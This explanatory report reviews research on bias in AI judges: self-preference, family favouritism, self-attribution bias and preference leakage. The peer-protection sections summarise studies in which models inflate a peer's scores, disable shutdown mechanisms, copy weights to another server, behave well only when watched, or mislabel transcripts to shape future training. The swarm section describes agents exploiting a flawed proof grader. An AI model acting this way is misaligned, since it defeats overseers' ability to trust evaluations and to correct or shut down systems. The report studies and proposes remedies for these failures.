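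Chae, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Self- and Other-Labels Induce Bidirectional Bias in LLM Judges*, avoided the problem of style by having models select story items instead of writing. Ten models each made 30 selections of 20 items from a fixed list of 200 one-sentence descriptions of events, characters, settings and styles. All ten then scored the 300 selections from 1 to 7, without knowing which model had made each one. A simple classifier could identify the model behind a selection 51% of the time, compared with 10% by chance, so the models had recognisable habits.

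Seven of the ten judges gave their own selections higher scores on average. Kimi K2.6 had the largest gap, at 1.09 points, but nearly every other judge also rated Kimi's selections highly. Chae and colleagues ran a regression that controlled for each judge's severity and the quality of each model's selections. The estimated self-preference was 0.18 points with all ten judges. It fell to 0.003 points (95% confidence interval −0.05 to 0.06) after excluding two judges that had given almost everything the same one or two scores.

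A second regression, which kept all ten judges and let self-preference vary between them, also showed no significant average effect. This eases the suspicion that dropping two judges after seeing their scores would normally raise. Self-preference varied a lot between judges, though, so an average near zero doesn't mean that each judge was impartial.

### Holding the answer fixed and changing the judge

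Medical answers gave a very different result. For Ansari, Natarajan and colleagues (2026), in *The Judge Is Not Impartial*, eight models, two each from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Qwen, answered 620 questions that practising US physicians had asked. Each model then ranked all eight answers to each question from best (1) to worst (8). The answers came in random order and without names. The main measure is

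Answer Rank Bias = average rank from the other seven judges − rank from the author's own judge

If the other judges rank an answer fourth on average and the model that wrote it ranks it second, the bias is +2. Both ranks are for the same answer, so writing well does not in itself raise a model's measured bias.

All eight judges favoured their own answers, with an average bias of +1.22 places (95% confidence interval 1.18 to 1.26). The table shows five of the judges. Its two columns of average ranks can be calculated from the win rates and the biases.

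| Judge | Own-answer win rate | Its rank for its own answers | Other judges' rank for them | Answer Rank Bias |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 89.5% | 1.7 | 4.7 | +2.94 |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 93.7% | 1.4 | 3.7 | +2.22 |
| Claude Opus 5 | 99.4% | 1.0 | 2.0 | +0.97 |
| Qwen 3.5 122B | 30.2% | 5.9 | 6.6 | +0.73 |
| Qwen 3.8 27B | 18.8% | 6.7 | 7.0 | +0.32 |

Claude Opus 5 has the highest win rate, mostly because its answers were the best. It was also about as biased as the measure allows, although its bias looks moderate next to that of GPT-5.6 Sol. The other judges already placed its answers at about 2.0, and nothing can rank above first, so its bias could hardly have exceeded 1.0.

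Scores, like win rates, can mislead. GPT-5.6 Terra scored its own answers 0.75 points lower than the other judges did, on a scale from 0 to 5, but ranked them 2.2 places higher. Presumably it scores all answers harshly, but its own slightly less harshly.

Guessing probably doesn't explain this bias for most of the judges. A judge that ranked at random would place its own answers at 4.5 on average. That is about 2.5 places worse than the other judges ranked Opus's answers, so guessing would make Opus look biased against itself. Guessing could explain some of the bias of the two Qwen models, whose answers were near the bottom.

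The more serious weakness is that the other judges' verdicts are not ground truth. If GPT-5.6 Sol's answers have a merit that only Sol detects, this measure counts Sol's correct verdict as bias. Ansari and colleagues have not finished their comparison with physicians' verdicts.

The models also conducted 200 consultations with a simulated patient. The bias there was smaller but still clearly above zero, between +0.53 and +0.62 places depending on how much of the conversation the judges read.

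### Favouring the family

The same problem of quality affects measurements of family preference. In *Who Judges Matters*, Awuni, Achenie and colleagues (2026) compared four families of open-weight models: Llama 3.1, Qwen 2.5, Gemma 2 and Yi 1.5. A judge from each family compared answers from every pair of families on 194 prompts, in both orders, for a total of 9,312 judgments (194 prompts × 6 pairs × 2 orders × 4 judges). No judge saw its own answers, because the answers from its family came from a different model.

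Comparing a judge's support for its own model family with its support for other families can mislead, because the families' answers differ in quality. The Qwen judge gave Qwen's answers 62.0% support and the other families' answers 46.0% on average, but Qwen wrote the best answers, so the 16-point gap may partly reflect quality. The Yi judge seems impartial, with 49.7% support for Yi and 50.1% for the others, yet it may still favor its own family, since Yi's answers were the worst.

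Awuni and colleagues instead compare how different judges rate answers from the same model family. Qwen's answers got 54.4% support from the other three judges and 7.6 points more from the Qwen judge. Yi's answers got only 42.1% from the other three judges, but also 7.6 points more from the Yi judge. The Yi judge, which had seemed impartial, therefore favored its own family as much as the Qwen judge, which had seemed biased. The extra support was 8.4 points for Gemma and 3.4 for Llama, and the average was 6.7.

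Even this overstates the favouritism a little. Each comparison has only one vote to share out, so a Llama judge that favours Llama takes support away from Qwen, which makes the Qwen judge look more favourable to Qwen by comparison. If all four judges are equally partial, an average of 6.7 points means each adds about 5 points for its own family.

The method can also understate family preference. The judges changed their verdicts in 55% of cases when the two answers swapped places, and Awuni and colleagues counted these cases as ties, which removed any family preference in them from the results. Unmeasured differences in quality don't seem to explain the preference they did find, because adding human verdicts on a subset of the answers left the estimate almost unchanged.

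Ansari and colleagues also found a family effect in their medical panel. Judges placed the two answers from their own family 1.27 places closer to first than judges from other families did. But one of those two answers was always the judge's own, so this doesn't show how much a judge favours related models in particular.

### How far method explains the disagreement

Judging from these studies, self-preference is mostly an illusion, absent, or large and universal. Much of the disagreement comes from what each study measured.

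Most of the apparent self-preference that Roytburg and colleagues removed was guessing, which Answer Rank Bias does not count as preference for the better models. Their models were also older and often weaker than those in the medical study. The self-preference that remained after the correction was largest on tasks with no single right answer. The baseline removed 99% of the apparent self-preference in maths, compared with 79% on AlpacaEval's open-ended requests and 68% in a test of truthfulness. Multiple-choice questions were an exception, as several models still clearly favoured their own wrong answers.

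When Chae and colleagues removed the writing, the preference disappeared. This suggests that judges favour their own writing style more than their own choice of ideas, although 20 items chosen from a list are a small sample of a model's ideas.

*Self-Preference Bias in Rubric-Based Evaluation of Large Language Models* (Pombal, Rei and Martins, 2026) contains the result that is hardest to fit into this account. A rubric is a list of criteria that the judge marks as met or not met. The study used criteria that a program can check, such as whether a piece of code passes a given test, so taste should not matter. Twelve judges assessed code for 177 programming problems. GPT-5 was 20 times as likely to mark a failed test as passed when it had written the code itself as when an unrelated model had written it.

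GPT-5's verdicts were right 97% of the time and both error rates were low, so that ratio sounds worse than it is. When Pombal and colleagues grouped the programs by how often all twelve judges got them wrong, GPT-5 still favoured itself in most of the groups, so the ratio wasn't simply due to GPT-5's rare failures being harder to spot.

But other judges can easily find a bug that the model that wrote it cannot see, which would make this an extreme case of shared error. Distinguishing shared error from self-preference would require showing GPT-5 the same bug in another model's code, much as Roytburg and colleagues did with wrong answers.

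Overall, the evidence for self-preference is weak when poor judges rate answers to questions with definite answers, and much stronger when good judges rate open-ended writing. Agents' reports on long tasks are usually closer to open-ended writing. It is unclear whether a judge that ranks its own prose first is biased or has a consistent idea of good prose, and the distinction may not matter much to an operator who disagrees with that idea.

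### Recognition, familiarity and commitment

A judge may favour its own work because it recognises the work as its own, because the text is familiar, or because it has just produced the work in the same conversation, and each of these causes needs a different remedy.

The evidence on recognition is mixed. Chae and colleagues took selections that a judge had scored almost equally without labels and labelled them either "your own selection" or "another language model". Half of the labels were false. Judges scored selections with the "own" label 0.43 points higher on the seven-point scale than those with the "other" label, regardless of who had made them. Compared with no label, six of the ten judges both raised their scores for work labelled as their own and lowered them for work labelled as another model's. In a second test, with 90 research proposals, the "own" label raised scores for novelty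 but lowered them for feasibility.

When Ansari and colleagues put the author's real name on every answer in the medical study, the bias fell only slightly, from 1.24 to 1.15 places. The judges may already have recognised their own answers, or a model may connect the words "your own" with itself more readily than its own name.

Under the familiarity explanation, a judge prefers text to which it assigns a high probability, which includes its own writing and that of related models. In Awuni and colleagues' panel, judges gave each token from their own family about twice the probability they gave tokens from other families. Adjusting for this difference reduced the estimated family preference by 61%. This doesn't prove that familiarity causes the preference, because judges might also assign higher probabilities to good writing.

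*Mitigating Self-Preference by Authorship Obfuscation* (2025) found that replacing two words in a text with synonyms made judges worse at recognising their own answers and somewhat fairer. When Mistral-Small's own answer was the worse one, the model correctly chose the rival's 33.5% of the time, up from 26.8%. This fits both explanations, since an unexpected synonym makes a text both harder to recognise and less familiar.

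Self-attribution bias is a separate tendency to rate an action more leniently because the conversation presents it as one's own. Khullar, Hopkins and colleagues (2026), in *Self-Attribution Bias*, had ten models rate the same action in two settings. In one, a user showed the action to the model in a new conversation. In the other, the action was part of the model's own earlier output, and the model rated it either immediately or when a user later asked. Because the action was identical, neither its quality nor its style can explain a difference in ratings.

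In one experiment, GPT-5 wrote patches for real software problems and then rated whether they were correct. When it rated them in a new conversation, it gave a working patch a higher rating than a failing one 99% of the time. When it wrote and rated the patch in a single reply, this fell to 89%, mainly because it overrated the failing patches. In another experiment, this bias toward its own work made a model five times as likely to approve a patch containing a security hole that a hidden instruction had told it to add. Claude Opus 4 sometimes rated the risk of leaking a confidential document at 9 or 10 out of 10 in a new conversation, but at 0 after it had leaked the document. Letting a model reason at greater length made no consistent difference.

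Stating who wrote the code mattered much less. Khullar and colleagues tried prompts that attributed insecure code to the judge, to another model or to nobody, and the average ratings were usually within half a point of each other on a ten-point scale. Half a point is 5% of that scale, and the 0.43-point difference in the label experiment of Chae and colleagues is about 7% of the range from 1 to 7, so the two results do not differ much.

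The bias is easy to miss in testing. In the coding experiment, it largely disappeared when a model rated a patch that another model had written, even when the conversation presented the patch as the rating model's own. Developers usually test a reviewer on a fixed set of examples that it did not write, so they may conclude that it is reliable and then use it to review its own work, where it is less reliable.

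### Judges and their students

Companies often train one model on text that another has written. In *Preference Leakage*, Li, Sun and colleagues (2025) showed that a judge tends to favour models trained on its own output, even if another company made those models. They had GPT-4o, Gemini 1.5 Flash and Llama 3.3 each answer 30,000 prompts, and trained copies of two small models on each set of answers. Each of the three large models then judged contests between a small model trained on its own answers and one trained on another large model's answers.

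Their measure compares a student's win rate under its own teacher with its average win rate under the two teachers. Suppose a student wins 60% of the time when its own teacher judges and 40% when the other does. The average is 50%, and 60% is a fifth more than that, so the leakage is 20%. The score for a pair of teachers is the mean of the two students' figures. For students based on Mistral-7B, with GPT-4o and Gemini as the teachers, Li and colleagues found:

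| Relation between the judge and the model that wrote the training data | Leakage |
|---|---|
| Same model | 23.6% |
| The writer was itself trained on the judge's output | 19.3% to 22.3% |
| Same family and same series | 8.9% |
| Same family, different series | 2.8% |

The effect was close to zero between GPT-4o and Llama 3.3. Where it did occur, it grew with the share of training data that came from the teacher, and no share was low enough to be safe.

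The judges did no better than chance at recognising their students' writing, so recognition can't be the cause. A small trained program correctly identified which of three students had written an answer 82% of the time, so the students had acquired some distinguishing features. Rewriting the answers to remove their style cut the leakage between GPT-4o and Gemini from 17.5% to 9.0%, while changing only the wording reduced it less.

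It is hard to know which models are related, because an operator can see that the reviewer and author models come from different companies but usually can't see whose text each was trained on.

### What blinding, rubrics and mixed panels achieve

Blinding is worthwhile because it removes the effect of labels and takes no extra effort, but it does little about other sources of bias. In the medical study, the bias was more than a full place even with all names hidden. Rewriting every answer in a common style removes more bias because it also hides how the author writes. In Chen and colleagues' tests, rewriting cut the DBG score of Llama-3.1-8B from 18.7 to 7.2 points. But a rewrite can introduce errors, and style and content may be hard to separate in a long technical report. Showing the work to the reviewer in a new conversation is a simple remedy for self-attribution bias.

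Rubrics do not reliably remove self-preference. In the medical study, the average bias was +1.22 places with five written criteria and +1.26 without them. Pombal and colleagues found much less self-preference when judges used rubrics than when they chose between two answers. But on HealthBench, a medical test whose criteria leave room for opinion, GPT-5 still gave itself 4 to 5 points out of 100 more than its general severity would predict, and the smallest Gemma model gave itself nearly 11 more.

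Mixed panels dilute the preference. If one judge in four adds 8 points for a related model, the panel's average rises by 2 points, but if three do, it rises by 6. When Pombal and colleagues took a majority vote of judges from five families, self-preference fell but did not disappear. They found that including good judges helped more than including different families. A panel can also be unfair to outsiders, because an author with no relative among the judges gets no bonus. Excluding an author's relatives solves this, but then different authors face different judges, and their scores depend partly on how severe those judges are.

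In Awuni and colleagues' data, a panel with a judge related to one of the two competitors reached a different outcome from a balanced panel in 18.5% of comparisons.

A second reviewer from another model family can correct other biases too. In *Chain-of-Models* (2026), one model checked another's verdicts when the prompt contained something misleading, such as a false appeal to authority. A checker from another family did better than one from the same family on three of the four biases tested. But *When the Judge Changes, So Does the Measurement* found that mixing families did not make the judges' errors independent when they all used the same prompt.

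### Favouritism without an agreement

Suppose four agents rate each other's reports, which are all worth 70 out of 100. X1 and X2 run on one family of models, Y1 and Y2 on another, and every agent adds 8 points for work from its own family. X1 and X2 give each other 78 and give the other two 70. Y1 and Y2 do the same. Someone who checks these marks for collusion will find two pairs of agents that consistently overrate each other, although the agents have not agreed to do so and expect nothing in return.

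Khullar and colleagues make a similar point about their own results, which they call "collusion-like failures". Models that are very unlikely to be scheming still approved their own bad actions. Agents with no secret plan can therefore still give unsound reviews, and lopsided reviews are not strong evidence of a plan.

In METR's investigation of the OpenAI agents, GPT-5.6 Sol mostly read transcripts from another OpenAI model, so it may have been biased toward a related model. Sol also had the largest bias of any judge in the medical study. That doesn't show Sol was lenient in METR's investigation, because ranking medical answers is a very different task from reading transcripts for misconduct. But if Sol was lenient, this kind of bias could have been the cause, without any intent to protect the other model.

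An operator can test whether the extra points come from family preference or collusion by giving X1 an anonymous report by a model from its own family that is outside the group and will never rate X1's work. Family preference should still add about 8 points, while an agreement between X1 and X2 should add nothing, because the author isn't a party to it. If the extra points remain, a fine for collusion is the wrong remedy, and the operator would do better to bring in reviewers from other families or check the reports directly.

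## When a rating decides another agent's fate

Operators sometimes use ratings to decide whether to keep, retrain or shut down the agent that did the work. A rater that knows this may inflate the score to spare the other agent, a behavior called peer protection.

A rater that favours its own model family would add points even if nobody used the mark, and one that trades favours expects something back from the author. A rater protecting a peer adds points only when failing would harm the author, and it needs nothing in return. An operator can therefore test for peer protection by changing what happens to agents that fail while keeping the work, author and rater the same.

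### An evaluator and a shutdown rule

Potter and colleagues at UC Berkeley and UC Santa Cruz made this comparison in *Peer-Preservation in Frontier Models* (2026). They tested eight models, including GPT-5.2, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.5, and never asked any of them to protect another agent.

Their follow-up, *Frontier models resist the shutdown of other models*, describes the scoring task in detail. A fictional company called OpenBrain asks an agent to score a second agent's 20 answers to questions in maths, science and general knowledge. A policy document says that the company will shut down any agent that averages below 80%. An accurate evaluation would put the second agent below that threshold.

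The evaluator also reads a memory file about the second agent, which has the same model name. According to the file, the two have played 47 rounds of games in which players can cooperate or exploit each other. In one version, the second agent nearly always cooperated and has a trust score of 9.5 out of 10. In two others, its score is 5.2 or 2.1. None of this affects whether the second agent's answers are right.

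Very little inflation can be enough to save the peer. Each of the 20 answers is worth 5 points, so a peer with 15 right answers scores 75%. If the evaluator accepts one wrong answer, the score rises to 80% and the decision is reversed. A 5-point difference would be easy to overlook in a table of average marks.

In the control condition, the agent does the same scoring but no document mentions a shutdown. The measure is

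peer protection = share of runs with an inflated score when the rule is present − share when it is absent

If an evaluator raises the peer's score above the threshold in 30 of 100 runs with the rule and in 12 of 100 without it, the difference is 18 percentage points. Leniency, shared errors and a preference for models from the same family should affect both conditions about equally, so subtracting one rate from the other removes most of their effect.

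Some other versions of the task are less clear-cut. In one, the evaluator scores word associations for creativity, and a generous score is harder to call dishonest than accepting a wrong answer in maths.

All eight models protected the peer in at least one of four ways: inflating scores, disabling the shutdown mechanism, complying only when they expected monitoring, or copying the peer's weights (its learned parameters) to another server. A model can therefore count as protective without inflating any scores. The study's best-known figure, "up to 99%", does not measure score inflation either. *Who Is Your Evaluator Protecting?* (2026) traces the highest rates to Gemini 3 Flash disabling the shutdown mechanism (99.7%) and Gemini 3 Pro copying weights (97%), and warns against reading them as how often models deceive in general.

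*Peer Preservation in LLMs* independently repeated the tests on five of the models. It confirmed that they protect peers, and mostly do so more when the peer has been cooperative, but could not confirm how often they do it. The rates for GPT-5.2 and Claude Haiku 4.5 came within 10 percentage points of the original ones, while those for Gemini 3 Flash differed by more than 20. When Potter and colleagues reran their unchanged test on Gemini 3 Flash, their results also differed from those they had published, perhaps because Google had altered the model in the meantime. Operators should probably not rely for long on a single measurement of an evaluator's honesty.

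### Self-evaluation in company

In *From Self-Preservation to Peer-Preservation*, a paper for the 2026 machine-learning conference ICML, Yang separated the effect of having a peer from the effect of judging one. Four models faced shutdown decisions in three conditions, in which they evaluated themselves without a peer present, themselves with a peer present, or the peer.

GPT-4o acted to preserve itself in 1% of cases when it was alone and in 43% when there was a peer. For Gemini 3 Flash, the rate rose from 2% to 83%. Yang found that peer protection also occurred as a distinct behaviour. The four models, which also included Claude Sonnet 4 and DeepSeek V3, responded in three ways: some worked around the rule, some refused to take part on principle, and some complied.

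The two large increases are in how models treated themselves, so they are not evidence of inflated peer ratings. They still matter for testing, because an evaluator that is almost perfectly honest when checked alone may behave quite differently in a group. *Agentic AI Weekly* (2026), the newsletter of Berkeley RDI, the centre behind the Berkeley study, reports that Gemini 3 Pro similarly disabled its own shutdown 31% of the time when a peer existed but rarely otherwise.

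### Changing what a verdict does

In *Agentic Misalignment in Summer 2026*, Lynch, Hughes and colleagues (2026) ran a cleaner test of whether consequences alter verdicts. They gave LLM judges 18 transcripts in which Claude Sonnet 4.6 refused an instruction, either to help with experiments meant to distress AI models or to help run political surveillance. The judge only had to say whether the model had followed its operator's instructions. Because the model had refused each time, the correct label was always "non-compliant".

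In the standard version, the prompt added that the developer would use transcripts with this label to train future models out of such behaviour. An accurate label would therefore make later models less likely to refuse. Each judge gave 90 verdicts:

| Judge | Wrongly labelled "compliant" |
|---|---|
| Claude Mythos Preview | 85.6% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 83.3% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 82.2% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 74.4% |
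| Claude Opus 4.6 | 62.2% |
| Kimi K2.6 | 14.4% |
| DeepSeek V4 | 12.2% |
| GPT-5.5 | 11.1% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 1.1% |

The judges could identify what had happened in the transcripts. Mythos Preview's error rate fell to 27.8% when the prompt left out the consequence, and to 16.7% when the prompt reversed it so that a "compliant" label would train the behaviour away. For Opus 4.8, reversing the consequence cut the rate from 74.4% to 3.3%. Family preference can't explain these changes, because the judge and the transcripts stayed the same.

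The gap between Claude and the other models is much weaker evidence, because Lynch and colleagues chose refusals on subjects that Claude models tend to care about and did not look as hard for subjects that would influence GPT or Gemini.

The judges were protecting a way of behaving in future models, so this is also not quite peer protection. The agent in the transcript has finished its work, and the label can't hurt it. Some of Opus 4.8's reasoning treated the future models as later versions of itself. But the effect on oversight is the same, since the operator asked for a verdict on what the agent did and received one on what should happen next.

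### Loyalty, imitation, objection or artefact

It is tempting to describe all this as AI systems standing up for each other. Berkeley RDI uses "peer-preservation" only as a label for the behaviour and makes no claim that the models have genuine intentions. At least four explanations are possible, and they predict different things:

| Explanation | What inflation should depend on |
|---|---|
| Loyalty to the peer | The relationship: it should be strong for a trusted partner and absent for a stranger |
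| Imitation of human stories | The plot: it should fade if the history is dull and the shutdown is a routine entry in a budget |
| Objection to deletion | The consequence: it should occur for anyone under threat and stop if a low score merely leads to a repair |
| Reaction to an artificial scenario | The staging: it should disappear when the same choice comes up in ordinary work |

Loyalty can explain why models protected cooperative peers more, but not why they also protected peers they had recognised as uncooperative. The replication then replaced the peer with a human employee who would lose their job after a low score. Across four models, protection did not differ significantly between the human and the AI, so any loyalty does not seem to be specific to other AI systems.

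The idea that evaluators object to the consequence of the rating fits these findings better. It would explain why a human gets similar protection, and why some Claude models refused the Berkeley tasks outright because they considered shutting down the peer unethical. It also fits how verdicts changed when Lynch and colleagues reversed the use of the label. However, a cooperative history did affect the results, which it shouldn't if evaluators object to deletion itself.

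Imitation is harder to rule out because people in stories also protect their friends, and sometimes strangers. It may be better understood as an explanation of where the objection comes from. The practical difference is that imitation should depend heavily on cues. An evaluator that reads about 47 rounds of trust games and then finds a shutdown rule has read the beginning of a familiar story. One control condition in *Frontier models resist the shutdown of other models* replaces the games with a record of small talk about weather, travel and astronomy, which is much less suggestive of such a story.

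The test setup may also have influenced the results. Fortune's *AI models will secretly scheme to protect other AI models* (2026) describes Google DeepMind's work on earlier experiments in which models schemed to preserve themselves. The scheming almost vanished when the prompts no longer stressed the goal's importance. Dawn Song, one of the Berkeley researchers, told Fortune that her team's prompts contained no such language. But they did tell the agent that it could not ask for clarification and should keep working until there was nothing left to do, which ruled out stopping to ask, the most natural response to an uncomfortable order.

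However, in some runs of a file-handling task, agents noticed that the peer's supposed weights were almost entirely zeros, and the team saw no major change in the agents' behaviour. This is some evidence that the models weren't just playing along, although it comes from a different task.

The most useful next experiment would keep the factual questions, where grading errors are clear, and vary one thing at a time. The peer could be a stranger or an old partner, and a score under 80% could lead to deletion, extra training or nothing. If the inflation changed with the consequence but not with the partner, that would rule out loyalty as the cause. Running the same comparison inside a company's normal review process, without a memory file or an invented employer, would test whether the staged scenario affected the results.

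The evaluator's motive affects which remedy to choose. Hiding the author's name works if the evaluator is loyal to that agent, but an evaluator that objects to deletion will protect an anonymous agent too. *Who Is Your Evaluator Protecting?* recommends hiding the consequence instead. The evaluator reports only on quality, and ordinary code that it never sees decides what to do with the score. This is easy to implement and probably worth doing, though a capable model may guess what its scores are for.

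Lynch and colleagues tried two other remedies. A stricter definition of "non-compliant" cut Mythos Preview's false labels from 85.6% to 6.7%, but in 75.6% of cases the model then returned no valid label, mostly because it declined to give one. With the original definition and an explicit option to abstain, the Claude judges mostly abstained, but Sonnet 4.6 still gave the false label 26.7% of the time. An abstention is far better than a false verdict because the operator can see it and send the case to a person, although that person must then do the work the judge was meant to save.

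### A hundred agents and an unread complaint box

Agents don't always shield each other. In September 2026 Davide Paglieri and five colleagues at Google DeepMind published a study of 100 agents, all running on Gemini 3.1 Pro, that worked together on 71 mathematical conjectures ranging from easy exercises to open problems. The agents had to write their proofs in Lean 4, a language that lets a computer check each step.

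Clark writes in *Import AI 472* that the agents could post on a public board, send private messages and read a shared library of every submission the automatic grader had accepted. The system prompt forbade cheating and said that the organisers would detect it and give it no credit.

After about an hour, the group had valid solutions to 37 problems. Then one agent found that the grader did not properly check whether an accepted file proved the original statement. That agent's invalid solutions went into the library, where other agents found them and copied the method. In 27 minutes, the group used it to get solutions to the remaining 34 problems accepted.

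The researchers sorted the agents by how they responded. Nine per cent used the exploit without hesitation, and another 5% held back at first and then joined in. The largest group, 62%, never noticed it. The other 24% refused to cheat and objected.

One objector, prover-beta, audited the library, warned other agents in private messages, filed formal reports and stopped work until someone restored the integrity of the results. Another, prover-rho, reproduced the flaw in its own workspace, declined to use it and wrote on the public board, "This conference is a sham!" Others demanded that the organisers take credit away from the cheats and reopen the problems, or proposed repairs to the grader.

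The complaints had no effect. They went to a feedback channel, and The Next Web's *100 DeepMind agents were told not to cheat. 14% did anyway* notes that the researchers read them only after the run. The agents themselves could not dispute a result, remove a false proof or penalise another agent. Paglieri and colleagues call this "a failure of institutional design, not of normative capacity" (quoted in tbreak, 2026). The same split between cheats, converts and objectors appeared in other runs.

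Of the 38 agents that knew about the exploit, 24 spoke out against it. They seem to have behaved very differently from the evaluators at OpenBrain, but their situation was also different. The cheats stood to lose only credit and would not be deleted. The objectors also had something to gain. Each problem closed as soon as the grader accepted a solution, so every accepted false proof took a problem away from the agents still working honestly. Their complaints were correct, but an agent in that position also has a reason to complain about a rival's good proof.

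### What peer criticism needs

The swarm produced plenty of criticism, but no one was there to act on it. The system needs to respond automatically before a person reads the complaints, because the whole episode took 27 minutes and someone who checked the channel every evening would have found all 71 problems closed. It could, for example, freeze a disputed proof and keep its problem open until someone has checked the proof.

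An automatic freeze lets agents use complaints against their rivals unless each complaint must include evidence. Prover-rho's report was valuable because the agent had reproduced the flaw, and anyone could repeat that test without trusting prover-rho. A single complaint of that kind deserves more weight than a count of opinions. Seventy-six of the 100 agents raised no objection. An operator who took their silence for approval would have concluded that the proofs were sound, but most of those agents had never looked.

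Honest agents also need to see that complaining works. One agent that turned to cheating had taken the warning against it seriously until it saw false proofs pass without penalty, and then decided that the warning "now appears to be a bluff". Others gave up on honest proofs after repeatedly losing problems to agents that cheated.

This conflicts with the advice to hide consequences from evaluators. Agents may stop writing bad reviews if they can't see that the reviews lead to anything, but they may soften them if they see that a bad review leads to a shutdown. One possible solution is to apply the visible consequence to the work rather than the agent. A successful complaint would remove the false proof and reopen the problem, and people would make any decision about the agent that wrote the proof later, based on more than one review. A simple test would be to run the DeepMind swarm under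 two rules, one that deletes agents proven to have cheated and one that deletes only their false proofs, and compare how many agents report cheating.

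## High marks in return for high marks: reciprocity and tacit collusion

With reciprocity, unlike peer protection, the rater gains too, because it gives a high mark in return for one it has received or expects.

In the earlier example of agents A and B, a fine averaging 2 points made honesty the better choice in a single exchange of reviews, although both would earn more if both inflated. If they will review each other again, A can base its decision to inflate B's next mark on whether B inflated A's last one, and honesty may no longer be the better choice.

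### When mutual inflation can last

Suppose an inflated mark leaves the rater *c* points worse off and the author *b* points better off, with *b* larger than *c*. In the example, *c* = 1 (the fine of 2, minus the 1 point of work the rater saves) and *b* = 3 (the points for a report that passes). When both agents inflate, each earns *b* − *c* = 2 points more per round than when both are honest.

Suppose each agent inflates the other's marks until it receives an honest review, then reviews honestly from then on, a strategy economists call a grim trigger. Later rounds count for less because the agents may not meet again or may prefer to have their points early. The discount factor δ, between 0 and 1, is the weight of the next round relative to the current one. If δ = 0.9 reflects only a 90% chance of another round, the pair can expect ten rounds in total.

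An agent that keeps inflating gains

(*b* − *c*)(1 + δ + δ² + …) = (*b* − *c*) / (1 − δ)

An agent that switches to honesty receives one last favour without paying for it, so it gains *b* now and nothing afterwards. Inflating is at least as good if

(*b* − *c*) / (1 − δ) ≥ *b*, which simplifies to δ ≥ *c*/*b*

With *b* = 3 and *c* = 1, a δ of one third is enough, so even two agents that will probably never meet again can sustain the exchange. This is a simple case of the folk theorem in economics, under which tacit collusion can last if the players are patient enough. *On the Fragility of AI Agent Collusion* (Keppo, Li and colleagues, 2025) bases its model of sellers on this theorem.

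Meeting the condition only makes it possible for mutual inflation to last once it exists. Two agents that both review honestly are also in equilibrium, because neither gains by doing a favour that the other won't return. For inflation to last, the agents also need to recognise each other and remember past reviews. They must not know which round is the last, because nobody can punish an honest review in that round. If they knew, both would review honestly in the last round, which would remove the threat of punishment from the round before, and so on back to the first.

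An operator can weaken the threat by changing partners. Suppose the same two agents meet in any later round with probability *q*. An honest review saves *c* now and loses favours worth *q*(*b* − *c*) on average in each later round, so inflation can last only if

*c* ≤ (*b* − *c*)δ*q* / (1 − δ)

With *b* = 3, *c* = 1 and δ = 0.9, the right-hand side is 18*q*, so the exchange fails when *q* is below 1/18, or about 5.6%. If the operator pairs agents at random from a pool of *n*, the chance of meeting a given partner is 1/(*n* − 1). The table shows the value of the future favours. Inflation can last where that value is at least 1 point, the cost of a favour.

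| Agents in the pool | Chance *q* of the same partner | Future favours, δ = 0.9 | Future favours, δ = 0.99 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 100% | 18.0 | 198 |
| 6 | 20% | 3.6 | 39.6 |
| 18 | 5.9% | 1.06 | 11.6 |
| 20 | 5.3% | 0.95 | 10.4 |
| 200 | 0.5% | 0.09 | 0.99 |

A pool of 20 is enough for agents that expect about ten rounds, but agents that expect a hundred need a pool of about 200. The calculation also assumes that only the disappointed partner retaliates. If every agent can read every review, and all stop favouring an honest reviewer, *q* is effectively 100% again, however large the pool.

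### Who pays for the favour

In this example any number of reports can pass, but operators often accept only the best few. Suppose five reports deserve 80, 75, 70, 65 and 60, and the operator will accept two. If all five authors receive an extra 20 points, the same two reports are accepted, and everyone bears the downsides of inflating without any benefit. If only the third and fourth authors add 20 points to each other's marks, their reports rise to 90 and 85 and displace the two best.

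When the number of prizes is fixed, trading favours helps a group only at the expense of outsiders. A pass mark lets a whole group gain by inflating marks, while a fixed number of prizes makes inflation more useful to pairs and small rings, whose members may have an explicit agreement. Small groups are also harder to detect from average marks. If two authors in a pool of fifty add 20 points to each other's marks, the average rises by only 0.8 points.

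### Retaliation on eBay

The best evidence of reciprocity in ratings comes from human raters. Until spring 2007, eBay buyers and sellers could rate each other as positive, neutral or negative after a sale, and the site posted each rating immediately. *Engineering Trust* (Bolton, Greiner and Ockenfels, 2012) examined about 700,000 sales from seven countries. When both sides left a rating, both ratings were positive 98% of the time.

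Sellers rated 87.4% of the buyers who had already rated them, but only 51.4% of those who had not. The two ratings were also more strongly correlated when the seller rated second (0.88) than when the buyer did (0.35).

Buyers' and sellers' ratings agreed much more when the seller went second. A bad sale that annoyed both sides could make their ratings agree without any retaliation, but it wouldn't explain this difference or the timing of the ratings. When both sides left a problematic rating (negative, neutral or later withdrawn), the seller's came second more than 85% of the time. Sellers who gave a negative rating did so a median of 0.77 days after a negative one from the buyer, compared with 2.98 days after a positive one. When only the buyer complained, the buyer had rated second in more than 70% of cases, too late for the seller to respond.

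If a buyer and seller are unlikely to trade again, *q* is close to zero and the formula predicts no retaliation. Bolton and colleagues suggest several reasons why sellers retaliated anyway. One is anger. Another is that the retaliation stayed visible in the seller's feedback history, where it could deter future buyers from complaining. A retaliatory rating also gave the buyer a reason to agree to withdraw both ratings, which eBay allowed. Changing partners therefore didn't protect honest raters, because the threat was public.

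Bolton and colleagues compared two reforms in the laboratory. One was blind feedback, in which neither side sees the other's rating before giving its own. The other, which eBay adopted, added detailed ratings that only buyers could give. As Klein, Lambertz and Stahl (2016) explain, eBay shows these only as moving averages, so a seller can't identify an individual buyer's rating. In May 2008 eBay also stopped sellers from giving buyers negative ratings.

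Trade on eBay seems to have improved as a result, although economists disagree about how. In *Adverse Selection or Moral Hazard, An Empirical Study*, Hui, Saeedi and Sundaresan attribute 49% to 77% of the improvement to poor sellers leaving or losing market share, and the rest to sellers improving their service. In *Market Transparency, Adverse Selection, and Moral Hazard*, Klein and colleagues find no increase in the number of sellers who left and conclude that sellers improved instead, because improving cost them less than leaving.

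The reform risked reducing the number of ratings, because reciprocity also encouraged people to leave them. Both sides left a rating in 64% of sales, compared with the 49% that Bolton and colleagues would expect if each had decided independently. An operator of AI agents can avoid this problem by making reviews compulsory.

### Airbnb hides reviews until both are in

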